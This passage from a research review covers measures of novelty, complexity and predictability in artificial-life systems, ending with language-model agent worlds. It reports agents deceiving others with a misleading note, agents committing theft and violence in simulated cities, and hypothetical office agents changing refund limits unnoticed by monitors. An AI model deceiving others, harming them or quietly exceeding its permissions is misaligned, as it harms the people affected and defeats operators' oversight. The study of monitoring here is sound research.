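The persistence filter gives each organism a label that its descendants inherit, and an organism passes if its label survives for t generations. A small t removes mutants that reproduce badly. Also removing harmless mutants requires a t longer than the time it takes for one organism's descendants to make up the whole population. Without selection, that takes a median of about 2N generations in a population of N asexual organisms, and can take far longer. Selection shortens this time, and a t equal to the population size worked adequately in Avida.

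The next step reduces each genome to its meaningful sites. An experimenter replaces each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and counts the site as meaningful only if fitness falls. Two genomes that differ only in code outside these sites then count as the same component.

MODES then calculates the following for the set of components that pass the filter:

- Change is the number of components that did not pass at the previous check.
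- Novelty is the number that have never passed before.
- Complexity is the largest number of meaningful sites in any one component.
- Ecology is −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is component c's share of the set. It is high when there are many components in similar numbers.

Suppose genotypes P, Q and R have 12, 9 and 15 meaningful sites, and P and Q are equally common whenever both are present.

| Check | Components that pass | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology |
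|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | – | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | P, Q | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | R | 1 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | P, Q | 2 | 0 | 12 | 1 |

Change is highest at check 4, but only because the population has returned to earlier forms.

Dolson and colleagues first tested the measures on NK landscapes, which assign a fitness to every string of N bits. Each bit's contribution to fitness depends on its own value and on those of the next K bits, and a higher K produces more separate fitness peaks. Their standard setting was a population of 200 strings with N = 20 and K = 3. Change fell close to zero, and novelty had stopped in all but one run by the end. When similar strings reduced one another's fitness, change and ecology rose but novelty did not, presumably because the population kept returning to strings that had already appeared.

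Only populations with a high mutation rate kept producing novelty to the end. Dolson and colleagues attribute this to drift, which kept new lineages alive for longer than t. A monitor for new abilities would register this novelty as a false alarm. Complexity reached the maximum of 20 in most treatments, whether the population had found a high or low fitness peak, so a maximum score did not mean the population had found the best solution.

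The Avida tests compared an environment that rewarded only efficient copying with one that also rewarded the nine logic functions. There were 30 runs at each of three population sizes. Without the extra rewards, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as organisms simplified their code. With those rewards, complexity was still rising when the runs ended. Novelty declined slowly and closely followed change, so these populations rarely returned to old genotypes.

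Change was also higher when logic functions were rewarded, because t was short enough for several competing lineages to survive. A long enough filter should have let through at most one genotype per check in either environment. Comparisons between populations are therefore fair only if t is the same relative to population size. Dolson and colleagues tested MODES on two systems whose behaviour they already understood, so the tests give little idea of how often it would be wrong about an unfamiliar one.

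Testing one site at a time also underestimates complexity when a genome contains backups. If it has two working copies of a routine, removing an instruction from either does no harm, so neither copy counts as meaningful. An office fleet with a spare payment script would look simpler than one that depends on a single copy.

### Passive and driven trends

A rise in complexity, even if measured correctly, does not necessarily mean that selection favours complexity. The biologist Daniel McShea calls a trend passive if variation merely spreads away from a lower limit, which raises the maximum even though lineages have no general tendency to become more complex. He calls a trend driven if selection favours greater complexity.

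A passive trend can be large. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the lowest possible complexity, and at each step every lineage moves up or down by one with equal probability, but none can go below its starting level. After 100 steps, average complexity will have risen by 7 or 8 and the maximum probably by more than 30. Many lineages will still be near the starting level.

Researchers use three kinds of data to tell the trends apart:

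- **The minimum over time.** If the simplest organisms also become more complex, the trend is probably driven. A minimum that stays put is weaker evidence of a passive trend, because selection can favour complexity in some lineages without harming simple ones.
- **Ancestors and their descendants.** Well above the lower limit, gains should clearly outnumber losses if the trend is driven, and the two should be about equally common if it is passive.
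- **The distribution within separate branches.** A driven trend should stretch the distribution towards high values within individual branches. A passive trend should do so mainly across the whole group. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* uses a version of this test that calculates how much of the overall skew arises within branches.

The results of these tests can depend on the measure of complexity. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (Moya, Oliver and colleagues, 2020) applied all three tests to 91 genomes. On one measure, 36 of the ancestor–descendant comparisons showed gains and only 2 showed losses. A related measure, which grouped the four DNA letters into two pairs, showed 15 gains and 15 losses. Moya and colleagues had to infer the ancestors from living species, but digital organisms and agents'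 files can have complete records, so an operator could compare each script with the actual script it came from.

Simulations offer a more direct test, because an experimenter can repeat a run without selection. Yaeger and colleagues did this in Polyworld, where agents with evolving neural networks look for food, fight and mate. They ran ten pairs of simulations. The first run in each pair proceeded normally, and the second, a shadow run, had births and deaths at the same moments but no selection. Each run lasted 30,000 steps, or about 400 generations.

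They measured the complexity of activity in the agents' brains, not of their genomes:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(x_i | X − x_i)

H(X) is the entropy of all the neurons together, and each term in the sum is the uncertainty left about one neuron when the others are known. C is zero if the neurons are independent, and high when they share information but still do different things.

For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity grew faster with selection than without it. It then levelled off, and the runs without selection overtook it at around step 7,000. From about step 8,000 onward, complexity was significantly higher without selection. Yaeger and colleagues conclude that selection first drove complexity up and then held it steady once the agents were good enough at surviving. An observer who compared only the final values (about 0.275 with selection and 0.33 without) would have missed selection's early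 effect. In three of the ten runs with selection, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because new behaviour had evolved.

When Yaeger and colleagues applied their version of physical complexity to the same runs, the ranking reversed. Physical complexity was much higher in the runs with selection, because random changes had scrambled the genomes in the others. The two measures track different things, and neither measures ability directly. In a further experiment, Yaeger and colleagues selected agents for neural complexity alone. The agents spun in circles, even though their average score reached about 0.9.

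### A population in which the measures diverged

Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) tracked several measures through the history of one population in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*. In their system, DISHTINY, digital cells live on a grid, share resources, send messages and form groups. The population evolved over 101 three-hour sessions. The researchers examined the most common genome after each session, and across the run they identified ten distinct forms of group growth, labelled a to j.

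One study measured adaptation by having each session's representative compete 20 times against the previous session's population. A representative counted as fitter if it won at least 18 times and less fit if it won at most twice. In 100 such comparisons, 57 representatives were fitter, 23 showed no clear difference and 20 were less fit.

Moreno and colleagues measured complexity in two ways. They counted the sites where disabling an instruction reduced fitness, and they counted the inputs, outputs and messages that cells used to their advantage. They tested inputs and outputs by swapping their values between processors, so a signal counted only if its content mattered.

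| Event | Sites that affect fitness | Useful inputs, outputs and messages | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new form, sessions 11 to 12 | 11 to 27 | – | – |
| Form d appears, session 14 | 25 to 43 | Little change, at 6 | Higher in some tests |
| Form e appears, session 15 | 31 | 17 | Higher in all tests |
| Form g appears, session 45 | 39 to 42 | Two more outputs | Higher in all tests |
| Form i, session 77 | Fewer than 10, from over 30 before the form appeared | – | Higher in all tests |

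Form e had fewer important sites than form d (31 versus 43) but almost three times as many useful connections to its surroundings. It probably did not descend from form d, so the lower count probably was not a loss within one lineage. Form i was fitter than its predecessors despite being much simpler by the first measure. Genome length followed a different pattern, growing from 100 instructions to about 800 by session 40, when the number of important sites had already peaked at 48. It jumped to about 1,500 at session 93.

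Competitors also affected the results. A second strain lived alongside the one under study, and when Moreno and colleagues tested whole populations without it, fitness appeared to fall in 16 sessions. With the second strain present, four of these sessions showed gains and three still showed losses. Testing office agents without the suppliers and colleagues they normally deal with could give wrong results in the same way.

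The study shows that these measures can diverge, but not how often they do, because Moreno and colleagues chose this population from 40 for the unusual, asymmetrical shape of its groups. Later genomes ran more slowly, so each timed competition covered fewer steps and was less likely to detect small effects. Part of the late fall in complexity may therefore be an artefact. Moreno and colleagues also found that 21 sets of changes that had seemed to have no effect were harmful in longer competitions.

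### Using a trained model to judge novelty

All these measures require someone to define components, behaviour or fitness. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, avoid this by using a model trained on large numbers of images. Their method, ASAL, turns the state of a simulation into a picture. The model converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures the model represents as alike. If z_T is the embedding at time T, then

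novelty at T = 1 − max ⟨z_T, z_T′⟩ over all earlier times T′

The angle brackets stand for similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings. If a picture's similarities to three earlier ones are 0.80, 0.97 and 0.91, its novelty is 0.03, because only the closest match counts. A run's score is its average novelty over time. Kumar and colleagues search for low similarity instead of subtracting it from 1, which gives the same ranking.

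Kumar and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to score all 262,144 rules in a family of cellular automata. Conway's Game of Life, known for the rich patterns it produces, ranked in the top 5%. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the score, since about 13,000 rules rank that high. In a separate search for diverse simulations, they judged by eye that CLIP and another image model, DINOv2, gave much better results than comparing pixels.

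The method works on any simulation that can be shown as a picture, and it needs no ancestry records, list of abilities or definition of a component. It can also detect stagnation. In one simulation, the embedding's rate of change levelled off just when the picture seemed to stop changing.

A 2025 successor, ASAL++, added a second model that takes a video of the simulation as input and proposes what should evolve next. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) tested it from nine starting descriptions, with eight rounds each. When each round aimed only at the newest proposal, novelty within a simulation rose by an average of 0.009 ± 0.004 from the first round to the last, although it fell for two of the nine descriptions. When each round also had to match all the earlier proposals, the average change was 0.002 ± 0.004, indistinguishable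 from zero. The second model also had biases of its own, proposing "pulsating bioluminescence" after starting from "a pepperoni pizza".

The drawback of this flexibility is that novelty now depends on what the observing model can distinguish. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of representation "embodies the observer". A hyper-parasite in Tierra might look almost the same as its harmless ancestor, while a new colour scheme could score as a major innovation. The score also has no persistence filter or shadow run, so a brief accident can count as novelty.

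An operator could apply the same formula to embeddings of the office agents' scripts, but a language model that reads their logs would have similar blind spots. If an agent translated the payment script into another programming language, the score might be high even if the fleet gained no new abilities. If the agent added two zeros to the script's refund limit, the text would barely change and the score might stay close to zero.

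## How far ahead evolutionary change can be predicted

Every measure described so far detects a new ability only after it exists, and most detect it only after it has persisted or spread. A forecast would give an operator more time. Whether one is possible depends partly on whether earlier changes gradually make an ability more likely, or whether it arises by chance and could have appeared at any time. Biologists and artificial life researchers have studied this by rerunning evolution from saved earlier points.

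### Replay experiments

In a replay experiment, researchers restart a population many times from each of several earlier states and count how often an ability evolves again. The fraction of restarts in which the ability evolves is called the population's potentiation for that ability. If the ability evolves in 4 of 50 restarts from generation 300 but in 30 of 50 from generation 450, something that happened between those generations made it far more likely. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) calls this a potentiating event, and calls the final step that produces the ability an actualizing event.

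Ferguson and Lalejini recommend keeping every setting of the original run except the random numbers, and giving each restart only as many generations as the original run had left. In a run of 1,000 generations, a restart from generation 300 would last 700 generations and one from generation 450 would last 550. Later restarts have less time to succeed, so longer runs can't explain a rise in their success rate.

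The best starting point is a full snapshot of the population. Restarting from one representative genotype takes less storage but removes any interactions that mattered. For example, a Tierra parasite restarted alone could not reproduce. Many digital platforms can repeat a run exactly from its random seed, so researchers can wait until something surprising happens and then rerun it with full records.

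*Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (Ferguson and Ofria, 2023) applied the method to learning in Avida. The organisms followed a path by reading a cue at each step and choosing a move. The cues for left and right were random numbers that differed for each organism, so an organism could not inherit their meanings and had to learn them during its life. Of 200 populations, 16 evolved learning within about 3,600 generations. Another 140 relied on error correction, in which an organism assumes that every turn goes the same way and backs up when it is wrong.

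Ferguson and Ofria took four lineages that had evolved learning and ran 50 restarts from every 50th step, up to step 1,000, where a step is a change of genotype between parent and offspring. They then tested every step in the window where the success rate had risen most. With a window of 100 steps, this takes about 6,000 runs per lineage instead of the 50,000 needed to test all 1,000 steps.

In one lineage, the success rate fluctuated around its original 8% before reaching 20% at step 400. It was 44% at step 450 and 84% at step 500, but learning did not appear until step 537. Until shortly before then, the organisms were in the lowest behaviour category, making little progress along the path. Tests of their abilities would have shown almost nothing while the chance that learning would evolve rose about tenfold.

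Some of the rise in the success rate came from single mutations that seemed innocuous when they arose. Ferguson and Ofria could partly explain these mutations afterwards, but found "no obvious signal" that would have identified them at the time. Their evidence is stronger for the overall rise than for the effect of any one mutation. They counted a mutation as potentiating if it raised the success rate by at least 25 percentage points. If the true rate stayed at 50%, a jump that large between two sets of 50 restarts would occur by chance about once in 160 comparisons, so a window of 100 steps could easily contain a false positive. They also chose lineages that had succeeded, so the success rate had to rise at some point.

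### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

Some preparatory changes make an organism less fit. In the original EQU experiment, the traced lineage lost a simpler function one step before it gained EQU, and undoing that loss removed EQU. *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) used replays to test whether populations needed such steps or merely happened to take them.

In one case, a mutation cut fitness by 9%. After a second mutation with no effect, a third completed EQU and raised fitness eightfold. Without the harmful mutation, the third would have cut fitness by 99%. Covert started 20 populations from the organism with the harmful mutation and 20 from its parent, and blocked any new harmful mutations. All 20 populations in the first group evolved EQU, and none in the second did. When Covert allowed harmful mutations again, 13 of 20 populations started from the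 parent evolved EQU. All 13 passed through a harmful mutation, and nine took the original route.

Across 50 populations, the lineages leading to the most common final organisms contained 626 mutations that cut fitness by more than 1%. Covert found that 36 of these became beneficial in combination with later mutations and survived to the end. In paired replays, 11 of the 36 led to significantly higher fitness than their parents did, none led to significantly lower fitness, and the other 25 showed no clear difference.

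An observer who treated each of the 626 losses as a sign of an approaching breakthrough would therefore have been right about 11 of them, or fewer than 2%. The true number may be somewhat higher, because Covert's search missed stepping stones that worked less directly. But most harmful mutations never enter a successful lineage, so an observer of a live population would be right much less often. In a blog post about the work, Covert wrote that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will matter.

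Harmful mutations as a group still had a predictable effect. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) reports that populations reached significantly higher fitness when harmful mutations could occur than when the system blocked them. Raising or lowering the mutation rate substantially reduced or eliminated this benefit.

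### Citrate use in bacteria

The best-known replays used living bacteria. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve initially identical populations of *E. coli* in a medium with a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which the species normally can't use when oxygen is present. Just before generation 31,500, bacteria that could weakly use citrate appeared in one population. Shortly after generation 33,000, bacteria that used it better became dominant, and the population grew several-fold.

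The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any population, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in this population. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, each population had probably undergone every typical genetic change several times, so one ordinary mutation was unlikely to be enough.

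*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the replays, first published in 2008. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion descended from 60 samples taken during the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often. According to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, the replays began from 12 points in the population's history and tested 40 trillion cells in all. Only a handful of citrate users arose, mostly from generation 27,000 or later.

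These results support the second explanation, although the ability remained very rare even in prepared bacteria. It appeared in none of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, so the ancestor's rate was probably below about one in 2.8 trillion, though not necessarily zero.

Genome sequencing showed that at least three branches of the population had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the ability to use citrate in oxygen appeared. All three contained bacteria that could evolve it, though not equally readily. Blount infers that several earlier mutations had made this ability more likely to evolve. It appeared when a duplication of DNA placed a copy of a silent citrate-transport gene next to a switch that is active in oxygen. Extra copies then strengthened the ability. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add that the innovation depended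 on the bacteria keeping their potential to adapt until competition eased.

Monitoring the population's size would have revealed the new ability about 1,500 generations after it arose. A test for cells that could grow on citrate might have detected it much sooner, but would have been negative throughout the many thousands of generations of preparatory changes.

### What a quiet period can hide

A long period without visible change can therefore mean either that preparatory changes are accumulating or that a new ability depends on a rare accident that hasn't happened yet. If the ability has a constant chance of one in 1,000 of arising in each generation, the expected wait is 1,000 generations at the start and still 1,000 after 5,000 generations without it. If preparatory changes are accumulating, the expected wait gets shorter. Visible performance may look the same in both cases. In another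 replay experiment, using programs evolved to solve a set problem, Ferguson and Lalejini found that the potential for success could rise without a corresponding rise in fitness.

Replays can distinguish the two because the success rate of restarts stays flat in one case and rises in the other. Ray's Tierra populations would be good candidates for this test because they had long quiet periods and sudden growth.

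Researchers can use the same method for prediction if they restart copies from the present and run them faster than the live population. The share of copies that develop an ability is an estimate of its probability. If an ability has an 8% chance of appearing, at least one of fifty copies would develop it about 98.5% of the time. If it has a 1% chance, that falls to about 40%. To detect the ability, researchers must also decide what to test for in the copies or read through what they have produced.

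To forecast how the office fleet will change, an operator could restore today's snapshot 50 times and give each copy last month's invoices. Suppliers would not reply to the copies as they do to the real agents, so the forecast would become less reliable as the copies' messages diverged from the recorded ones. The copies would also need to run without access to real payments.

Some quantities are much easier to forecast than inventions. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population in Lenski's experiment became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, while typical pairs of populations differed by only a few percent. Someone who knew the history of eleven populations could have predicted the twelfth's fitness quite well without foreseeing that it would start using citrate. Similarly, an operator may be able to forecast how many invoices a fleet of agents will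 process next month, but not that two of them will start issuing refunds.

### Adaptations that no algorithm can list

Other limits would remain even for someone who knew a system's rules and starting state exactly. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove one for deterministic systems whose rule a computer can calculate and which never run out of new states. Their definitions are as follows:

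- A system is adapted at time t if a program of at most ε bits can work out what the environment is like from the system's state at that time.
- It converges weakly if it is adapted at infinitely many times, δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on.
- It shows strong open-ended evolution if its complexity keeps exceeding earlier levels and never falls back significantly.

Complexity here means one of three measures that give random strings low scores. One of them, sophistication, is based on a near-shortest description of an object, split into a program that captures the object's structure and a random remainder. Sophistication is the length of the program alone, so a string of zeros and a string of coin flips both score low.

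Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that if a system converges weakly and shows strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can calculate δᵢ from i. Any algorithm can identify only a bounded number of the adapted states.

The proof is by contradiction. If one program could calculate every adaptation time, then that program, the system's rule and the number i would together describe the i-th adapted state. The program and the rule have a fixed length, however large i becomes. When i looks random, it adds almost no structure, so the state's sophistication can exceed a fixed amount only by something like log log i. Ignoring constants, that is about 4 bits when i is a million and 5 when it is a trillion. Infinitely many values of i look random, so complexity would keep falling back to nearly the same low level, which contradicts strong open-ended evolution.

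No general method can predict whether and when any given system will make even a single adaptation. A system could display an irrelevant pattern until some computer program halts, then display one that matches its environment. A method that could always predict when such systems adapt could also determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

### Why short-range forecasts remain possible

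The theorem rules out a method that is always right about an endless series of adaptations, but a method could still be right about the next few, or right most of the time. For example, the theorem is compatible with an estimate that 84% of restarts will evolve learning. A deterministic system can also be run forward to any chosen time, although there may be no faster way to find out what it will do.

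The assumptions also limit how far the result applies. A real computer has finite memory, so a closed deterministic simulation must eventually repeat itself. The only example of strong open-ended evolution that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give cannot run on any computer, because each step requires a solution to the halting problem. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their result extends to every suitable measure of complexity. Deployed agents are also not closed systems, because they keep receiving emails and other inputs from outside. These inputs make forecasting harder for a more ordinary reason than undecidability.

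López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, looked for signs of open-endedness in small networks. Each network had 100 nodes that were on or off, and each node followed a randomly chosen rule based on the states of other nodes. The score they used, Ω, rewards a network for settling into one repeating cycle after another:

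Ω(T) = (1/T²) × Σ dⱼkⱼ

Here T is the number of steps observed, kⱼ is the length of the j-th cycle and dⱼ is the time the network spends in it. A network that sits in one fixed state for 1,000 steps scores 0.001. One that spends 500 steps in a cycle of length 100 and then 500 in a cycle of length 200 scores 0.15.

López-Díaz and colleagues simulated 1,000 networks at each of 18 levels of connectivity for a million steps. Ordinary deterministic networks scored close to zero. Occasional random switches between sets of rules gave the highest scores in sparsely connected networks whose nodes all updated together. When the networks had uneven connections and random update times, the same switching gave scores of almost zero. Rules that depended on context did best in densely connected networks of both kinds.

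The experiment shows that the source of variation and the structure of a network jointly affect how many lasting patterns appear. It does not test undecidability, although López-Díaz and colleagues describe the successful mechanisms as related to it. A deterministic network of 100 nodes has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, so anyone with enough time could compute all its future behaviour. The researchers also reported the best settings for each mechanism, which favours mechanisms with more settings to adjust. Because the nodes are fixed in advance, Ω cannot detect a new kind of component, as they acknowledge.

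In practice, limited computing power restricts forecasts long before undecidability does. A million steps cover only a tiny fraction of 10³⁰ states, and in Avida even 50 restarts per step left considerable noise.

### Early-warning signals

Statistical early-warning signals require far less computation than replays. They come from the study of systems such as lakes, which can turn from clear to murky abruptly after years of gradual pollution. As such a system approaches a tipping point, the forces that return it to its usual state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

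A simple model shows why other statistics change too. Let xₜ be the distance from the usual state at time t:

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + random shock

The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. It is also the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. The variance of x is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − φ². As φ approaches 1, recovery slows, and the autocorrelation and variance both rise.

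| φ (autocorrelation) | Steps until a tenth of a disturbance remains | Variance of x, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 50 |

In the office fleet, x could be the backlog of unprocessed invoices. As the workload approaches the most the agents can handle, the backlog from a busy day takes longer to clear, and an operator might notice this before the fleet falls permanently behind. The variance of the backlog alone would be an unreliable sign, because it also rises when invoices arrive more irregularly.

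The signals work only if a stable state loses its stability gradually, disturbances are small, and measurements are frequent enough to follow the recovery. A sudden invention may not meet the first condition. When an agent writes a payment-matching script in one session, the old way of working may have been stable until then, so nothing would have caused φ to change beforehand. The same is true of a mutation that completes an ability in a population where nothing else is changing.

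In artificial life, the signals may work better for predicting collapses than inventions. Ray's two populations died out after their genomes became too long to copy accurately, and the problem probably worsened over many generations. A population approaching that limit might recover more and more slowly from a temporary loss of members.

Ferguson and Ofria came closest to testing for warnings of a new ability, but they examined the effects of individual mutations, not recovery times or trends in variance. Researchers could test for such warnings directly by starting populations from steps 400, 450 and 500 of the same lineages, removing half of the organisms from each, and seeing whether recovery slows as the chance of evolving learning rises from 20% to 84%.

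## What happens when language-model agents share a lasting world

A language model's weights stay fixed, so whatever an agent works out during a run is lost when the agent stops, unless it has left the result where others will find it. Two experiments from 2026 gave agents a world where the things they leave behind last. TerraLingua compared populations that could read what earlier agents had written with populations that could not, and Emergence World compared populations that ran on different models. Neither experiment tested the agents' abilities directly, so most of the evidence about those abilities has to come from what the agents wrote and did.

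### Notes that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around. Each run starts with 20 agents, all using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. An agent begins with 50 units of energy, loses one at every step and gains more by walking onto food. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. At each step it sees the cells around it and chooses one action, such as moving, giving energy to a neighbour, stealing from one, or spending 50 units to create an offspring. It can also send a message to any agent in view.

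An offspring inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's personality, which is a list of numbers for traits such as openness and dominance. It doesn't inherit its parent's memory, a short text that each agent rewrites at every step. Since a run can last 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifespans, knowledge survives only if agents pass it to one another.

Agents can message each other while they are close together, but an artifact can still reach other agents after the one that wrote it has died. In TerraLingua, an artifact is a named text of up to 500 tokens (word fragments) that an agent leaves in a cell, either for a set time or permanently. When another agent enters the cell, the text becomes part of its prompt, and the agent can then edit the artifact, carry it away, give it to another agent or destroy it. In one run, an agent left markers to find its own way around, and others later used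 them to navigate and find food.

This kind of inheritance can fail in ways that genetic inheritance cannot. Agents see positions relative to themselves, so a note that lists food at (6,6) is correct only where it was written, and an agent that carries it elsewhere will look in the wrong cell. Agents can also write misleading notes on purpose. One agent wrote a warning that food was sparse in the south, and in its recorded reasoning, it gave its aim as keeping others away from that area. Because artifacts are only text, they can help a population only by changing what their readers do.

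### An observer that is also a language model

A single run can produce thousands of artifacts, too many for people to read. The TerraLingua team therefore used two Claude models as an "AI Anthropologist", which reads the logs after a run and cannot influence it. The observer has three tasks:

- It labels behaviour by applying tags from a fixed list, such as foraging, deception or specialisation, to the logs of agents and groups. It has to support each tag with an exact quotation, and it checks its tags against the log in a second pass.
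- It scores each new artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all earlier artifacts in the run. The final score is the average of five attempts.
- It reconstructs lineages by judging which earlier artifacts influenced a new one. For this it receives the author's observations, memory and reasoning at the time. It gives each link a confidence between 0 and 1, and the team's measurements of lineage depth use only links that score at least 0.7.

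Avida records ancestry directly, whereas here the observer has to judge it. The paper reports that the team compared the observer's analyses with human assessments, but it gives no results. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from a different novelty judge, which rated 98 research ideas, half of them written by people. When the judge only had to decide whether an idea was novel, it agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The comparison may slightly favour the judge, because its answers were compared with the experts' combined scores. The result also may not apply to notes about food on a grid, which are very different from research ideas.

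The published examples give reason for caution about the observer's scores. The observer scores what is new in a text, and a text can describe an ability that nobody has. An "Energy Sharing Hub" with instructions to activate it to transfer 10 units of energy scored 4 out of 5, although no artifact in TerraLingua can transfer energy. A note that read "Hello, I'm alive!" received the full 5 points at the start of a run, when there was almost nothing to compare it with. A reminder to record hazards near food scored 0.4, though it may have been more useful than either. Averaging five attempts reduces random variation but not a bias that all five share.

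### When agents could not read the notes

The team ran eight conditions with five random seeds each. In the core condition, food was scarce, agents saw only one earlier step of their history, and they received a short instruction saying they had no set goal. Each of the other conditions changed one feature of this setup, except abundance, which changed two. Dashes in the table mark values that the paper gives only in graphs.

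| Condition | Difference from core | Average run, in steps | Artifacts per agent | Text complexity | Greatest lineage depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | – | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.68 | 175 |
| Inert | Agents could create artifacts but not read them | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.60 | 51 |
| No motivation | Prompt contained only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 | – | 152 |
| Long memory | Agents saw their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 | – | 200 |
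| Abundance | Plentiful food, and agents saw their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 | 0.63 | 102 |
| Creative | Prompt urged agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 | 0.73 | – |
| Artifact cost | Each artifact cost 10 units of energy | – | – | 0.60 | – |
| No personality | Agents had no personality traits | – | – | 0.68 | – |

The inert populations produced a very large number of artifacts in total because they lasted longest, although their individual agents wrote less than those in the core condition. No agent could read any of these artifacts, but an operator who counted them would have ranked the inert populations among the most productive.

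Lineages show the difference better than volume does. The deepest lineage averaged 51 links in inert runs, where agents couldn't read artifacts, and 175 in core runs. The inert figure is a useful baseline because agents that can't read artifacts can still build on notes they remember writing or on messages from others, and the observer can see influence where there was none. Core runs went well beyond this baseline despite being shorter on average, which is good evidence that agents built on what they had read.

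Depth counts the links in a lineage, not generations of agents. A lineage of 175 links in about 1,670 steps gains a link roughly every ten steps, and an agent can live for 100 steps, so one agent repeatedly revising its own notes could account for many of the links. The ranking of conditions also depends on whether depth is normalized. TerraLingua ranks the core condition first after dividing each depth by the maximum for its run, but the long-memory populations had deeper lineages in absolute terms, in less than half the time.

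Readable artifacts showed no sign of helping populations survive. The inert populations lasted about a third longer than the core ones, although with five runs each the difference may be due to chance. The team suggests that agents coped better when they had less to take in. If so, the inert condition removed both the information in the notes and the burden of reading them. Giving agents irrelevant notes of the same length would have separated the two effects.

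Access to artifacts appeared to change how agents treated one another. Inert groups had the lowest scores for division of labour and collective memory, though these scores depend on the observer's tags. Inert agents also stole energy far more often than agents in the other conditions, based on action counts that do not depend on the tags.

The complexity scores are harder to interpret. They combine four properties of an artifact's text: how rare its words are in Wikipedia, how large it is after compression, how improbable it is according to GPT-2 (an older language model), and how deeply its grammar is nested. Core artifacts scored higher than inert ones, as expected if agents were refining earlier work. But the highest score came from the creative condition, whose populations lasted little longer than a single lifespan and so had almost no time to build on earlier generations' work. The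 instruction to be creative probably led agents to write more elaborately. None of the four properties depends on whether a text is true or useful, so an elaborate manifesto could easily score higher than an accurate map of where food is.

Ranking the conditions by novelty produced yet another order. In the abundance condition, 1.06% of artifacts scored above 4.2, about five times the share in the core condition, but their lineages were shallower. The TerraLingua team concludes that novelty must be judged alongside persistence, lineage depth and complexity. Some of the novelty figures also rest on very few artifacts. The creative populations hardly reproduced, so their five runs produced roughly 1,000 artifacts in all, and the 0.19% that scored above 4.2 amounts to about two artifacts.

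### Five simulated cities

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared five simulated cities of ten agents each over 15 days. The agents had lasting memories, more than 120 tools, and roles such as scientist, explorer or conflict mediator. They needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could propose new rules at a town hall, where a proposal needed 70% of the vote to pass. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the simulation included a working tool for each.

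Four cities each used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The setups were otherwise the same. Akkil and colleagues graph the total number of crimes, and Huxiu's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini cities.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Tools added by agents |
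|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, the last dying on day 4 | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, the last dying on day 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Akkil and colleagues sorted the worlds into types but did not apply their definitions consistently. They define collapse as fewer than half of the starting agents still operating before the end of the run. The Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds all collapsed by this definition, but Akkil and colleagues labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction", which by definition has an intact population, and the mixed world "complexity".

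The platform supplied the tools for committing the crimes, so the crimes were not new abilities. The prompts also gave agents reasons to use those tools. Every agent's prompt listed punching as a way to gain influence, but also described violence as criminal. The conflict mediator's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontation as one suggested method. All five worlds had the same prompts, so the prompts do not explain the differences between worlds, but they do make the number of crimes a poor guide to what the same models would do under ordinary instructions.

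### The tools that agents added

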